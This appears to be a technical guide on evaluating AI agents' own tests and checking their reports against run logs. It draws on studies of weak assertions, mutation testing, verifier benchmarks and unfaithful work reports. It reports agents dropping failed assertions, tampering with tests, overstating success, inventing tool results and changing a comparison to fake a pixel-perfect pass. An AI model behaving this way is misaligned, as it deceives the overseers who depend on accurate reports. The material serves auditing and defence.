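An agent that leaves failed assertions out of its report weakens the evidence, as in the earlier example of an agent that reported only one of its three checks. The effect grows with the number of assertions. Suppose an agent writes five assertions that err independently, each of which passes 90 per cent of correct jobs and 40 per cent of wrong ones. Only 1 per cent of wrong jobs will pass all five (0.4⁵), but 92 per cent will pass at least one (1 − 0.6⁵), and an agent that reports only its passes can present a clean record for any of those.

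| Result | Correct jobs | Wrong jobs | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five assertions pass | 59% | 1% | 58 |
| At least one passes | Over 99.9% | 92% | 1.1 |
| Exactly two pass | 0.8% | 35% | 0.02 |

Suppose that two of the five assertions pass and the agent deletes the other three. A reader who thinks the agent wrote only two will calculate an L of about 5.1 (2.25²) and raise a 60 per cent prior that the job is right to 88 per cent. A reader who knows about all five will calculate an L of 0.02 and lower the same prior to about 3 per cent.

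If all five assertions are always wrong in the same cases, incorrect work passes either all of them or none. Dropping the assertions that fail then makes no difference, but four of the five were already redundant.

Agents sometimes also tamper with tests to make them pass, so a company should keep the tests it relies on where agents cannot change them.

### How common weak assertions are in agents' tests

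Published estimates of how many agent-written tests have this problem range from a small minority to a large majority, mainly because researchers have counted different things. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) gives the highest estimate. It examined the changes that five coding agents made to 86,156 test files between December 2024 and July 2025. In 80.2 per cent of the files, the agent had added no assertions or only weak ones. Assertions counted as weak if they only checked whether something existed, was true or had been called, and as strong if, for example, they compared a value with an expected one or checked for a particular error.

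This figure exaggerates the problem, because a file that an agent only edited may already have contained good assertions. For newly created files, where the whole content was visible, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18 per cent for OpenAI Codex to 67 per cent for Claude Code. Codex produced 65 per cent of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in the study, so it strongly influenced the total. The study did not include tests written by people for comparison.

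*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) counted individual assertions in Python tests and rated 85.37 per cent of agents' assertions as strong, compared with 88.1 per cent of people's. This is compatible with the figure of 80.2 per cent, because the study that produced that figure counted test files without assertions as weak, while such files add nothing to a count of assertions. The small gap between agents and people may also come from the method, which left 11.58 per cent of agents' assertions unclassified but only 1.46 per cent of people's. If all the classified assertions not rated strong were weak, weak assertions would make up about 3 per cent of the total for agents and 10 per cent for people.

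Both studies classified assertions by their form, so an equality check counted as strong even if the test itself had assigned both values. Their results therefore don't show how many "strong" assertions could never fail.

Leith had AI agents score tests one by one, and a person verified the most serious findings. The sample included tests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written while building a program from scratch, plus tests from Django and from Pandas, a library for data analysis. The scoring covered several of the faults described above, including swallowed errors, overly broad mocks and skipped tests. Serious or moderate cases appeared in 19 of Claude's 298 tests (6 per cent), compared with 3 of 342 from Django and 1 of 344 from Pandas.

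Overall, however, Claude's tests caught real bugs about as well as those of Django and Pandas. When Leith undid the program change that accompanied each test, 96.6 per cent of Claude's tests failed as they should, compared with 97.7 per cent for Django and 95.4 per cent for Pandas. Some tests were certain to fail because undoing the change removed the function they tested. This probably raised Claude's score most, since its whole program was new. Leith had also developed that program, and the result may not hold for other projects.

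The largest comparison, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), found little difference in quality. It compared accepted pull requests that involved an agent with others in the same project, using 114,134 pull requests from 391 Java projects. The odds that newly added tests had an oracle were 1.71 times as high when an agent was involved. Differences in "test smells", which are signs of poor design in test code, were borderline. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (2026), an earlier study by the same group, also found largely similar levels of these smells, which included empty and skipped tests.

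Milanese and colleagues also found that pull requests involving an agent deleted existing tests less often than other pull requests, with odds 0.51 to 0.77 times as high. Agents therefore do not appear to be removing inconvenient tests on a large scale in work that projects accept. The data do not cover failing tests that an agent wrote and discarded before submitting, which are the ones that matter for the selection effect.

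Counting assertions or smells does not show how well tests work. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) found that agents' tests contained more assertions for their length than people's, but did not establish whether the agents' tests caught more faults. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (Alves, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) counted 512 smells in tests by GPT-4o, Amazon Q and Llama 3.3. The most common was poor cohesion between test cases, which makes tests harder to maintain but does not stop them from failing when the code is wrong. Those models are also well behind current ones.

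Bromley has a separate agent review new tests for weak assertions, branches that pass either way, values that the test itself supplies, and missing edge cases. On one project, the agent found problems in 30 per cent of pull requests. Nobody has published how many of those were false alarms, so a company that copies the idea should first try the reviewer on tests it knows are sound.

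## Showing that a check can fail

Reading a check can reveal many of these faults, but trying it on wrong work is often quicker and depends less on the reader's attention. If the check passes the wrong work, its pass on the finished work is no evidence against that kind of error. The easiest way for a company to test this is to run the check before the agent starts. Planting one known fault takes more effort, and planting hundreds mechanically takes the most. The company should also try the check on correct work done in an unexpected way, because a check that rejects everything would succeed in all the other trials.

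### Running the check before the action

Before the agent changes anything in the ticket system, the claim "no overdue tickets are open" is false, so a working check of that claim must fail. A search for the mistyped status "opened" passes even then, which shows that the check is faulty. Running checks before the work also exposes a check that reads the wrong database, an assertion about an empty list, and a mock that always returns a closed ticket.

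Programmers who write tests before the code normally see each test fail before they make it pass, but an agent that writes tests for finished code skips this step. If its tests all pass the first time, nobody has seen one fail, and running them may show very little. Reading the tests carefully could help, but people who ask an agent for tests because they find testing a chore are unlikely to do it. The remedy is to break the code on purpose, watch the test fail, and then restore the code.

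Even when an agent writes its tests first, someone still has to confirm that each test failed and that the agent did not change it between failing and passing. Nobody has to watch this live, because a harness can save the files before the change and run the finished tests on them later. Leith did much the same by undoing the program change that accompanied each test.

*Terminal-Universe* (2026), which describes a way to turn records of agents' runs into new command-line tasks, requires such a trial. The agent that writes the tests must run them on the unmodified files. At least one test for the missing feature must fail, and it must fail because an assertion fails or the feature is absent, not because the test file is broken. Tests that protect existing behaviour must pass, and the agent must reject the task if any of them fails.

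The cause of the failure matters because a check with a wrong password or a misspelt column name also fails before the action. Checks that should pass before the action need a different test. In the ticket job, a search for tickets closed too early correctly returns 0 before the run, so this result does not show whether the search could find one.

Running a check on the state before the action also shows only that it can detect one kind of failure, in which the agent does nothing. The agent's own search for open tickets that have gone more than 30 days without a reply returns 212 before the run and 0 afterwards, so the check looks sound. There are actually 226 overdue tickets, but 212 out of 1,000 seems plausible to anyone who doesn't have a separate count.

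### Planting a known fault

A tester can expose the flaw in the agent's search by planting a ticket that the search should find but doesn't. In a test copy of the ticket system, the tester adds an open ticket whose last reply was exactly 30 days ago and reruns the search. The count stays at 0. The table shows what each search returns when the planted tickets are added one at a time to a copy made after the agent's run.

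| Search for open tickets | Before the run | After the run | With a planted ticket at 60 days | With a planted ticket at 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status "opened", 30 days or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Status "open", more than 30 days | 212 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Status "open", 30 days or more | 226 | 14 | 15 | 15 |

The agent's search finds the ticket open for 60 days but misses the one open for exactly 30, so only the 30-day ticket reveals the mistake. The tester therefore has to choose the planted ticket from the company's wording. An agent that believes the rule is "more than 30 days" sees nothing wrong with a ticket open for exactly 30 days and would not think to plant one.

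The tester should leave the agent's notes unchanged while planting the fault. A check that only reads the field `overdue_closed` will then still pass, which shows that it does not read the tickets. The tester should also open the planted ticket to confirm that it is there, because the check would also pass if the fault had never reached the system. It is safer to plant the fault in a copy of the system, since staff might try to answer the ticket in the live one.

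Programmers can find out whether a test can fail by switching off the code it is meant to check. Ma and colleagues disabled a library's resizing code, and all 29 resizing tests still passed.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing plants faults on a larger scale. A program makes many copies of a piece of code and puts one small fault into each, for example by replacing `>=` with `>`. These faulty copies are called mutants. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it; otherwise the mutant survives and points to a gap in the tests. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, give the usual definition of the score:

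mutation score = mutants killed / all mutants

Suppose the ticket function correctly uses the condition `days >= 30` and has two tests. One checks that a ticket stays open at 10 days, and the other checks that a ticket closes at 60 days.

| Mutant | Tests at 10 and 60 days | Tests at 10, 30 and 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| `days < 30` | Killed | Killed |
| `days == 30` | Killed | Killed |
| Always close | Killed | Killed |
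| Never close | Killed | Killed |
| `days > 30` | Survives | Killed |
| `days > 29` | Survives | Survives |

The two tests kill four of the six mutants, a score of 67 per cent. Adding a test at 30 days raises the score to 83 per cent. No test can kill `days > 29`, because for whole numbers of days it gives the same answers as `days >= 30`. It is an equivalent mutant, which differs from the original in its text but not in its behaviour. (If the company counted fractions of a day, a test at 29.5 days would kill it.)

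Without the equivalent mutant, the three tests score 100 per cent, but that score covers only the faults on the list. A function with the condition `days >= 29` would pass all three tests and close tickets a day early.

No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, and Kiele and colleagues cite an estimate that 5 to 20 per cent of all mutants are equivalent. Sorting them by hand takes time, but Bhardwaj and colleagues show why testers should not skip this step by assuming that every mutant that passes the check is equivalent. Discarding all of those mutants makes the measured false pass rate 0, however bad the check is.

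Somebody therefore has to decide from the requirement whether a mutant is faulty, without looking at the check's result. That decision can also be wrong. In one case, a model changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and labelled the change as a fault. The check correctly passed it, because the two numbers are equal. If the researchers had trusted the label, they would have changed a check that was already right.

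Some mutants neither pass nor fail. When Bhardwaj and colleagues undid one repair, their program ran indefinitely, so the test for that repair never finished. They recommend giving each mutant a time limit and recording any that exceed it as killed, separately from ordinary passes and failures.

Mutants can be made from data and text, not just programs. Of the 78 files that agents could change in one catalogue of tasks, only 19 were Python code, and most of the others held data or text, so the mutations for those tasks alter data files, documents and tables as well as code. For the ticket job, a program could reopen a closed ticket or close a recent one in a copy of the system, then run the check.

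### What a mutation score predicts

The agent misread the company's rule when it wrote the function, but its tests at 29, 30 and 31 days would get an excellent mutation score. The function's condition is `days > 30`, and the tests fail when it is changed to `days > 29`, `days > 31`, `days == 30` or "always close". They also fail when it is changed to `days >= 30`, which is the rule the company asked for. Mutation testing counts that change as another detected fault, because it measures only whether the tests fail when the current code changes.

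In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) studied how well coverage and mutation scores predict whether LLM-generated tests detect real bugs. Two earlier studies, mostly of tests written by people, had found that much of the scores' apparent value came from the number of tests. Zhao and colleagues examined the same question using 318 methods from 17 Java projects, with a faulty and a repaired version of each method. Eleven models wrote 101,123 tests in 13 configurations, because two of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning. A set of tests detected a bug if at least one test passed on the repaired method and failed on the faulty one.

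When the models wrote tests from the repaired code, the configurations with higher mutation scores also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was the same for branch coverage, which measures how many of the program's branches the tests run. Holding the number of tests constant lowered both correlations only moderately. But among test sets from a single model, both were weak.

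A mutation score may therefore help a company choose a model for writing regression tests, but it poorly predicts which of that model's test suites will catch a bug. The comparison between models has only 13 data points, and its result depends on how the score is defined. When the score counted only mutants in code that the tests run, the correlation was 0.49 and not statistically significant. The models, which include Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4, are no longer current.

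When the models wrote tests from the faulty code, coverage hardly predicted whether the tests would detect the fault. For example, one model was given a method that wrongly judged two equal texts to be different, and wrote a test requiring that result. Mutation testing does not apply in such cases because it requires tests that pass on the original code, and the tests that matter are those that fail on it. A company should therefore confirm by some other means that the code is correct before relying on a mutation score.

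### Faults the author did not choose

Catching a hundred planted faults shows little about a check's quality if the author of the check also chose the faults. Both come from the same idea of what might go wrong, so the trial measures only whether the author is consistent. In the ticket job, the agent would plant tickets at 31 and 60 days, and its own search would find them all.

Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore made two sets of faults without consulting the gates they wanted to measure. For one set, a program damaged finished work that the gates had accepted. They barred this program from loading a gate, reading its source code, singling out tasks by name or starting another program, and an automatic test enforced these rules. The researchers concede that the faults are not completely independent of the gates, because the same people wrote the gates and the rules for damaging the work.

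The other set came from five agents that saw each task's purpose and the finished work, but not the gate. They had to make a change that met the stated requirement literally but defeated its purpose. One change kept the heading of a required contract clause but negated the obligation beneath it. Another split a password in two so that a search for passwords would miss it. This set exposed 16 defects in the gates.

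After repairs, the gates caught all 171 mechanical faults and all 38 faults written by agents. Zero false passes in 209 trials does not prove that the true rate is zero, so the researchers report an upper bound. When there are no false passes in n trials, the Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate such bounds, gives

upper bound = z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / (209 + 3.84) ≈ 1.8%

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were 1.8 per cent, a run of 209 trials without a false pass would occur only about 2 per cent of the time.

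The calculation generously treats the 209 faults as separate trials. The 171 mechanical faults came from using an empty file, a file of blank space and a file of filler text on each of 57 tasks, but a gate that rejects an empty file will probably reject a blank one too. Counting each task once would raise the upper bound for the mechanical set from 2.2 to 6.3 per cent.

The researchers themselves point out a more serious problem. They had used these same faults to find and repair weaknesses in the gates, so the zero shows only that these faults no longer exposed any. To test this, they froze the gates and damaged the work in a new way, keeping its structure but removing its content. Documents kept their headings with nothing underneath, and programs kept their functions with no code inside.

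The gates passed 21 of these 67 new faults. The researchers reviewed all 21 and found that seven were not faults. One task, for example, required tests without fixed waiting times, and emptying the tests had removed them. That left 14 false passes among 60 faults, or 23.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 14.4 to 35.4 per cent. The researchers did not review the 46 faults that the gates rejected. Some of those may also have been harmless, which would make the actual false pass rate higher.

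The researchers did not draw the faults from real runs, so neither 1.8 nor 23.3 per cent estimates how often these gates would pass an agent's real mistakes. But the difference shows that a clean result means little after someone has repaired a check against the same faults, so a new kind of fault tests the check far better than another hundred of the old kind.

Another approach is to let somebody read the check and try to get past it. Kiele and colleagues gave five models a small Python problem, its correct solution and the few tests that came with it, and asked for a mutant that would pass those tests. A much larger set of tests then decided whether the mutant was really faulty. The researchers used problems from two benchmarks:

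| How the mutants were made | Passed the original tests but were faulty, HumanEval | The same, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| By a model that saw the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| By a model that did not see them | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| By a program with fixed rules | 4.4% | 5.7% |

This is an efficient way to find gaps, at least in small test suites such as the original ones, which averaged about eight tests per problem in HumanEval and three in MBPP. It does not measure how often ordinary mistakes would pass the tests, because the models designed these faults to escape them.

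### Correct work done another way

The trials so far favor strict checks, including ones that reject correct work. For example, a check for the ticket job might look in the log for 226 separate "close" commands. It fails before the run, catches every ticket left open and passes an agent that closes tickets one by one. But it rejects an agent that correctly closes all 226 with a single bulk command.

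*VerifierBench* measures how often agents' checking programs, or verifiers, accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. It tested verifiers that agents had written for 222 tasks on 4,993 hidden solutions, including correct solutions reached in different ways, ordinary mistakes and attempts to deceive the verifier. Across 19 models, the verifiers rejected 79 to 96 per cent of the wrong solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 per cent of the correct ones.

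GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score. On average, its verifiers rejected 94.6 per cent of wrong solutions and accepted 67.4 per cent of correct ones. At these rates, a correct solution is about 12 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, and a wrong solution is about 3 times as likely to fail as a correct one. A pass is therefore stronger evidence than a failure, whereas the opposite was true in Luo and colleagues' study of mostly narrow checks. The verifiers in *VerifierBench* more often imposed conditions that correct work did not have to meet.

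The problem was worst in tasks where the verifier had to judge a sequence of actions or the resulting state of an environment, as in the ticket job. On those tasks, the models' verifiers accepted an average of 27.7 per cent of correct solutions, compared with 40.2 per cent for software changes and 79.2 per cent for tool calls.

### Confirmatory self-testing

Before submitting a verifier, the agents could test it on solutions they wrote themselves, but this had not exposed the unnecessary conditions. To find out why, the researchers examined 16 faulty verifiers by GPT-6 Astra. For eight of them, the agent had tried only correct solutions that already met the unnecessary condition. *VerifierBench* calls this "confirmatory self-testing".

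One of these verifiers judged repairs to Django and wrongly rejected any repair that changed certain source files. The agent tested the verifier on a correct repair in a different file and on an incorrect repair, and got the results it expected. More correct repairs in the permitted files would not have exposed the mistake, and more incorrect repairs would not have either, because the verifier might reject those for the wrong reason.

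In the other eight cases, the agent never got a correct solution to pass, and said so in its final message. One verifier, for a bank's customer service, rejected all nine correct solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless search of a customer's past disputes. The agent had used up its allowed trial runs before it could complete a test with a correct solution. The researchers chose these 16 verifiers to explain known failures, so the even split does not show how common each cause is.

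Extra reasoning made the shortage of trial runs worse. In one harness, the agent used up its trial runs before writing the verifier on 30 of 32 customer-service tasks at high reasoning effort, but on none at low effort. An agent that writes a check should therefore save some trial runs to test the finished version.

A psychology experiment shows people testing their ideas in a similar way. In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, Wason (1960) told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. He asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three, and told them whether each set fitted. A participant who suspected that each number had to be two more than the last might try 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. But the numbers only had to increase. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the participant's rule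 and would also have got a "yes".

Klayman and Ha (1987) replied in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that trying examples that fit one's own rule is often a sensible strategy. It fails in Wason's task because the suspected rule is narrower than the true one, so every example that fits the suspected rule also fits the true one. If the suspected rule is too broad, an example that fits it can violate the true rule and show the error.

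The agent in the ticket job is in the same position as Wason's participants. Every ticket that fits "more than 30 days" also fits "30 days or more", so trying tickets at 31, 60 and 90 days can't reveal the misreading. If the agent had misread the rule as "20 days or more", a ticket at 25 days would fit its reading and expose the error. An agent writing a check doesn't know whether the check is too strict or too lenient, so it needs to try both correct work that the check might reject and wrong work that the check might accept.

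Wason's participants also had somebody who knew the right answer. An agent has to decide for itself whether its trial solution is correct, so it can choose a revealing case and still learn nothing. The agent in the ticket job tested a ticket at exactly 30 days but wrote down the wrong expected result.

*VerifierBench* recommends tracing every condition in a check to something in the task. The agent should then change one detail that the task leaves open, to confirm that the check still passes, and break one requirement, to confirm that the check fails. The researchers did not test whether this advice improves the checks.

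### Several right answers and several wrong ones

*TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines these trials in one benchmark of 300 programming tasks. Each task comes with an unfinished program and ten hidden attempts to complete it, of which five are correct, including a reference solution, and five are wrong. Agents wrote tests from the requirement. To succeed, the tests had to fail on the unfinished program, accept all five correct versions and reject all five wrong ones.

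The best of 14 configurations, which used Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded on 28.00 per cent of the tasks. It scored 59.67 per cent under the more common standard, which requires only that the tests fail on the unfinished program and pass on the reference solution. More than half of the test suites that met the common standard therefore gave the wrong result on at least one of the other nine versions. Rejecting wrong versions was not enough, because the tests also had to accept correct ones. GLM 5.3's tests rejected 86.33 per cent of the wrong versions, the highest share among the best configurations from six model families, but they accepted only 50.33 per cent of the alternative correct versions, and the model succeeded on 11.33 per cent of tasks.

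These results depend on the original tasks' tests, which Li and colleagues used to decide which versions were correct. Two experts had reviewed those tests and excluded tasks about which doubts remained.

The researchers also sampled 50 failures from each of the six configurations and removed 14 timeouts. Two experts then classified the remaining 286:

| Cause of the failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
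| The tests did not cover the behaviour that was wrong | 99 (34.6%) | Tests for a poker program never compared a straight with a low ace against three of a kind |
| The tests covered it but judged the result wrongly | 143 (50.0%) | Tests for a program that separates groups of brackets counted the groups but did not look at their contents |
| The tests themselves did not run properly | 44 (15.4%) | A test passed an extra value to a function by accident and failed even on the reference solution |

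Running the tests on one correct solution would expose the mistake in the last row. But the poker and bracket tests had already failed on the unfinished program and passed on the reference solution, and they still missed some errors. Only running them on an incorrect program with that kind of error revealed the gap.

A company will seldom have ten versions of a job, but it can ask several agents to produce some. Li and colleagues had three agents each write a repair and a set of tests. They then ran each agent's tests on the other agents' repairs, and a separate reviewer compared the tests' assertions with the requirement. For both models tried, this raised the success rate by 6 to 7 percentage points over picking one of the three sets of tests at random. The method would not help if all three agents misread the requirement in the same way.

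### Checks that did not run

A trial can give a false result if part of the check never runs. *VerifierBench* reports such a fault in the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. The paper had planned to use 37 of the benchmark's tasks but removed them all. It removed 35 of them because the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests and tests marked as expected to fail as passes.

The fault probably affects the original Terminal-Bench and not version 2. Some of the affected tasks, such as "blind-maze-explorer-5x5", belong to the original collection, though this is only indirect evidence. The fault alone is therefore no reason to doubt the evaluator in Luo and colleagues' study, which used version 2.1.

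Counting skipped checks as passes can favour faulty work. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) describes a system that checked finished software builds but skipped some checks on builds it considered unsafe to test. In that system, a skipped check was strong evidence of a fault. Over four runs, the system skipped these checks on 144 of 895 broken builds but on only 1 of 972 acceptable ones. The runs may have included some of the same builds, so the totals are not fully independent, but the pattern was the same in each run.

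Leaving such cases out of the count can be just as misleading. In an early measurement by Bhardwaj and colleagues, 84 of 233 trials ended with the message that the gate could not run. The researchers left these trials out of their calculation, and the false pass rate looked perfect. But 24 of the checking programs gave this message when a file was empty or damaged, which was the faulty work they should have rejected.

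*Terminal-Universe* forbids its test writers to skip tests, so a missing feature always counts as a failure. If a check must allow skipping, its report should list passes, failures and skipped cases separately, and the three numbers should add up to the number of cases it was meant to run.

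## Judging an agent's checks from its record

Planting a fault requires the check and a copy of the system. A reviewer may have only the agent's final report and the log of its run, which lists each tool call and its result. These are often enough to judge how much the agent's checks are worth.

### The procedure

1. List the claims in the report. Split any sentence that could be half true, such as "all tests pass and no overdue tickets remain".
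2. Find the observation behind each claim. It should be something a tool returned after the last change to the work in question.
3. Ask what that observation would have shown if the claim had been false. Consider at least two cases: the agent's action did nothing, or it did the wrong thing.
4. Mark the claim as supported if a false claim would very probably have produced a different observation. Mark it as partly supported if this is true only of a narrower claim, and write that claim down. Mark it as unsupported if there is no observation, or if the observation would have looked the same either way.

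An unsupported claim may still be true. If the log contradicts a claim, the reviewer should note this separately, because the work probably needs repair and not just another check.

For step 2, the reviewer should use the results the harness recorded, because a model can write text that looks like a tool result. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, earlier models often invented tool calls and results as if a command had run.

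### Auditing the ticket job

Here is an invented log of the ticket job:

| Line | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the request | "Close every ticket that has had no reply for 30 days or more. Write the rule as a tested function." |
| 2 | Wrote a function with the condition `days > 30` | File saved |
| 3 | Wrote tests for 29, 30 and 31 days that expect no, no and yes | File saved |
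| 4 | Ran the tests | 3 passed |
| 5 | Ran the function on all open tickets | 212 of 1,000 selected |
| 6 | Closed the selected tickets | "Success" 212 times |
| 7 | Searched for open tickets with `days > 30` | 0 found |
| 8 | Wrote "closed all overdue tickets" in its notes | File saved |

The final report reads: "I closed 212 tickets, and no overdue tickets remain open. The function follows your 30-day rule, and all tests pass. Customers have received the usual closing message."

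Line 1 contains the company's wording, so the reviewer should compare the later lines with it. The misreading appears in line 2 and again in line 3, as an expected result. A reviewer who skipped line 3 would see only the three passes in line 4. Line 5 shows which tickets the function selected, but not whether they were the right ones. Line 6 covers only those 212 tickets, line 7 reuses the condition from line 2, and line 8 is the agent's own note.

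The reviewer can now mark the five claims:

| Claim | Observation | If the claim were false | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent closed 212 tickets | Lines 6 and 7 | Line 7 would have found any ticket that had stayed open | Supported |
| No overdue tickets remain open | Line 7 | The search would have found a ticket at 31 days, but not one at 30 | Partly supported: none remain above 30 days |
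| The function follows the 30-day rule | Line 4 | The tests would still have passed | Unsupported, and line 1 contradicts it |
| All tests pass | Line 4 | The output would have shown a failure | Supported |
| Customers have received the closing message | None | The log would look the same | Unsupported |

The claim that all tests pass is accurate, but it could mislead a reader who takes it as evidence that the function is right. From the second verdict, the reviewer knows to look next in the ticket system for open tickets at exactly 30 days.

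### Unfaithful reports in real projects

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) similarly compared reports with logs in their preprint *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They call a claim unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the agent's records support. Their data came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents.

To find clear cases, they started with 1,221 passages that an earlier study had marked as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept those in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the mistake. This left 395 claims. Two researchers compared the claims with the records independently and developed a classification from the differences. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They could classify 339 claims, and some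 fell into more than one category:

| Category | Claims | Example | What a reviewer can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", when the agent had pushed its changes to the wrong repository | Which required result did the agent observe, and under what conditions? |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | "All clean", when the agent had filtered out everything except a line counting the files checked | What did the full output show? |
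| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for the silence without ruling out the others | What rules out other causes? |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | "Deployed and healthy", when the health check had tested the previous version | Does the evidence concern this version? |

Many of these reports described real work. In the "Done" case, the agent had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but then pushed the result to the wrong place. A reviewer who confirmed only that the tests had passed would have accepted the report.

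In 56 claims (16.5 per cent), the agent offered an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent rebuilt a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode and started it with a mock in place of the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that it should now start normally. When the user tried it in OpenCode, it hung. Step 3 of the audit would have shown that the test was too weak, because it would have passed whether or not the plugin worked with OpenCode's real services. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the test result and said that it had not checked startup in OpenCode.

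In another case, an agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create missing database tables, then reported that the tables would now exist. The routine discarded every instruction it received because each block of instructions began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, but it based its report on that edit and did not check whether the tables existed.

These percentages describe mistakes that a user noticed and an agent admitted, so the mix may differ among mistakes that nobody challenged. To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled other sessions and examined one report from each. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The developers all chose to publish their logs, so the rate may differ in company projects.

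At that rate, reviewers should audit reports routinely, not only when something looks wrong. If time is short, they can start with the claims that determine whether they merge, deploy or build on the work.

### Automating the audit

A model can do part of this reading. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to list the claims in a report, compare them with the log and look for the kinds of mistakes the team had classified. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They compared both methods' results with human judgments of 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

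| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it flagged | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Faithful claims that it flagged | 2.24% | 4.17% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unflagged claims that were unfaithful | 3.33% | 9.80% |
| Overall score (macro-F1) | 93.06% | 80.42% |

A flag from FaithDetector multiplied the odds that a claim was unfaithful by about 39 (0.8698/0.0224). When it raised no flag, the odds that the claim was faithful rose by a factor of about 7.5. Both ratios are far better than those for most of the agents' own checks described above.

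Like the detector, the people who labelled the claims worked from the logs and did not rerun the work. The scores therefore measure how well the detector agrees with a careful reader of the log, and both could miss the same errors. The study also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the classification, because FaithDetector's instructions were more detailed in other ways.

In one report, FaithDetector detected that a page described as having "infinite scroll" had a "Load more" button instead. In another, it wrongly flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file. The log showed that the file had not existed before and that the command had succeeded, but the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. A reviewer who knows that the ticket system always sends a closing message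 could accept the agent's claim about that message for the same reason.

### When every report claims full verification

An agent's general statement that it has verified everything may be worthless. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that compares combinations of models and harnesses, examined the 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 failed in the openJiuwen harness. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. Of the 45 runs, 35 ended with a final report, and all 35 stated that the agent had verified every requirement.

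Even if an agent made this claim in every report on correct work, the claim's likelihood ratio among runs that end in a report would be only 1, so the claim gives a reviewer no reason to trust the work. Including the ten failures without a report raises this upper limit to about 1.3 (45/35). The figures come from one model in one harness, with one run per task.

In three of the 35 runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy and explained it away. It blamed a defect in its own test program, a fix it had already applied, or behaviour that had existed before it started. Each time, the official evaluator later rejected the work on the point the agent had dismissed. A reviewer should therefore search the log for failures that the agent's report omits or excuses, and check whether the agent ever tested its explanation.

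In another run, an agent got its own check to pass by changing what it compared. Its task was to design the circuitry of a game console whose video output matched a reference image pixel by pixel. The agent could not see the reference, so it built its own model of the console and compared the two outputs. It made real repairs that cut the mismatch by more than 99%. It then compared frame 60 from its model with frame 40 from the circuit, got a mismatch of zero and reported a pixel-perfect result. The evaluator found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. In a different harness, the same AI model reached zero by repairing the remaining defect, and it passed every test.

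The final reading was zero in both runs, so the reviewer has to look at what changed between the last failure and the first pass. The pass may be genuine if the agent changed the work. If the agent changed the comparison, it needs a reason from the task for doing so, just as it would to loosen an assertion.

Asking the agent to check again did not help in this case. openJiuwen automatically asks the model to recheck all requirements before it finishes. The agent rechecked for seven more turns, but used the same comparison and reported the same result. This kind of request did not decide the outcome in any of the paired runs that Li, Zhou and colleagues read.

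### "Generated and verified"

An agent may also verify less than the user asked for. *SCATE* (Gu, Nashid and Mesbah, 2026) describes a session in which a user asked Google's Gemini CLI to write tests for a Java class and cover as much of it as possible. The agent reported that the tests had been "generated and verified". When the user asked about coverage, it answered that the tests ran about 42 per cent of the lines and 31 per cent of the branches, and that more testing was needed.

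The claim is partly supported, because the tests existed and ran successfully. But the user had asked for maximum coverage, and more than two-thirds of the branches were still untested. A report with the coverage figures would have made the gap obvious.

Gu and colleagues chose this example to introduce their own system for supervising agents, so it does not show how often this happens. It does suggest that when an agent reports only "verified", it is useful to ask the agent for the number the task was about, then look for a tool result that confirms it.

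### What developers measure

Some developers now test whether a model makes false reports before they release it. They publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, contains three relevant measures. A fourth comes from the company's June card, as reported by the agency Digital Applied (2026).

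| Measure | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False completion claims | "Claiming a task is complete, successful, or verified when it is not", in simulated scenarios | Mythos 5.1 scored lower than earlier models |
| Lying about its own work | The final report clearly contradicts what the model did in a training task | Mythos 5.1: 0.18%; Opus 4.6: 0.59% |
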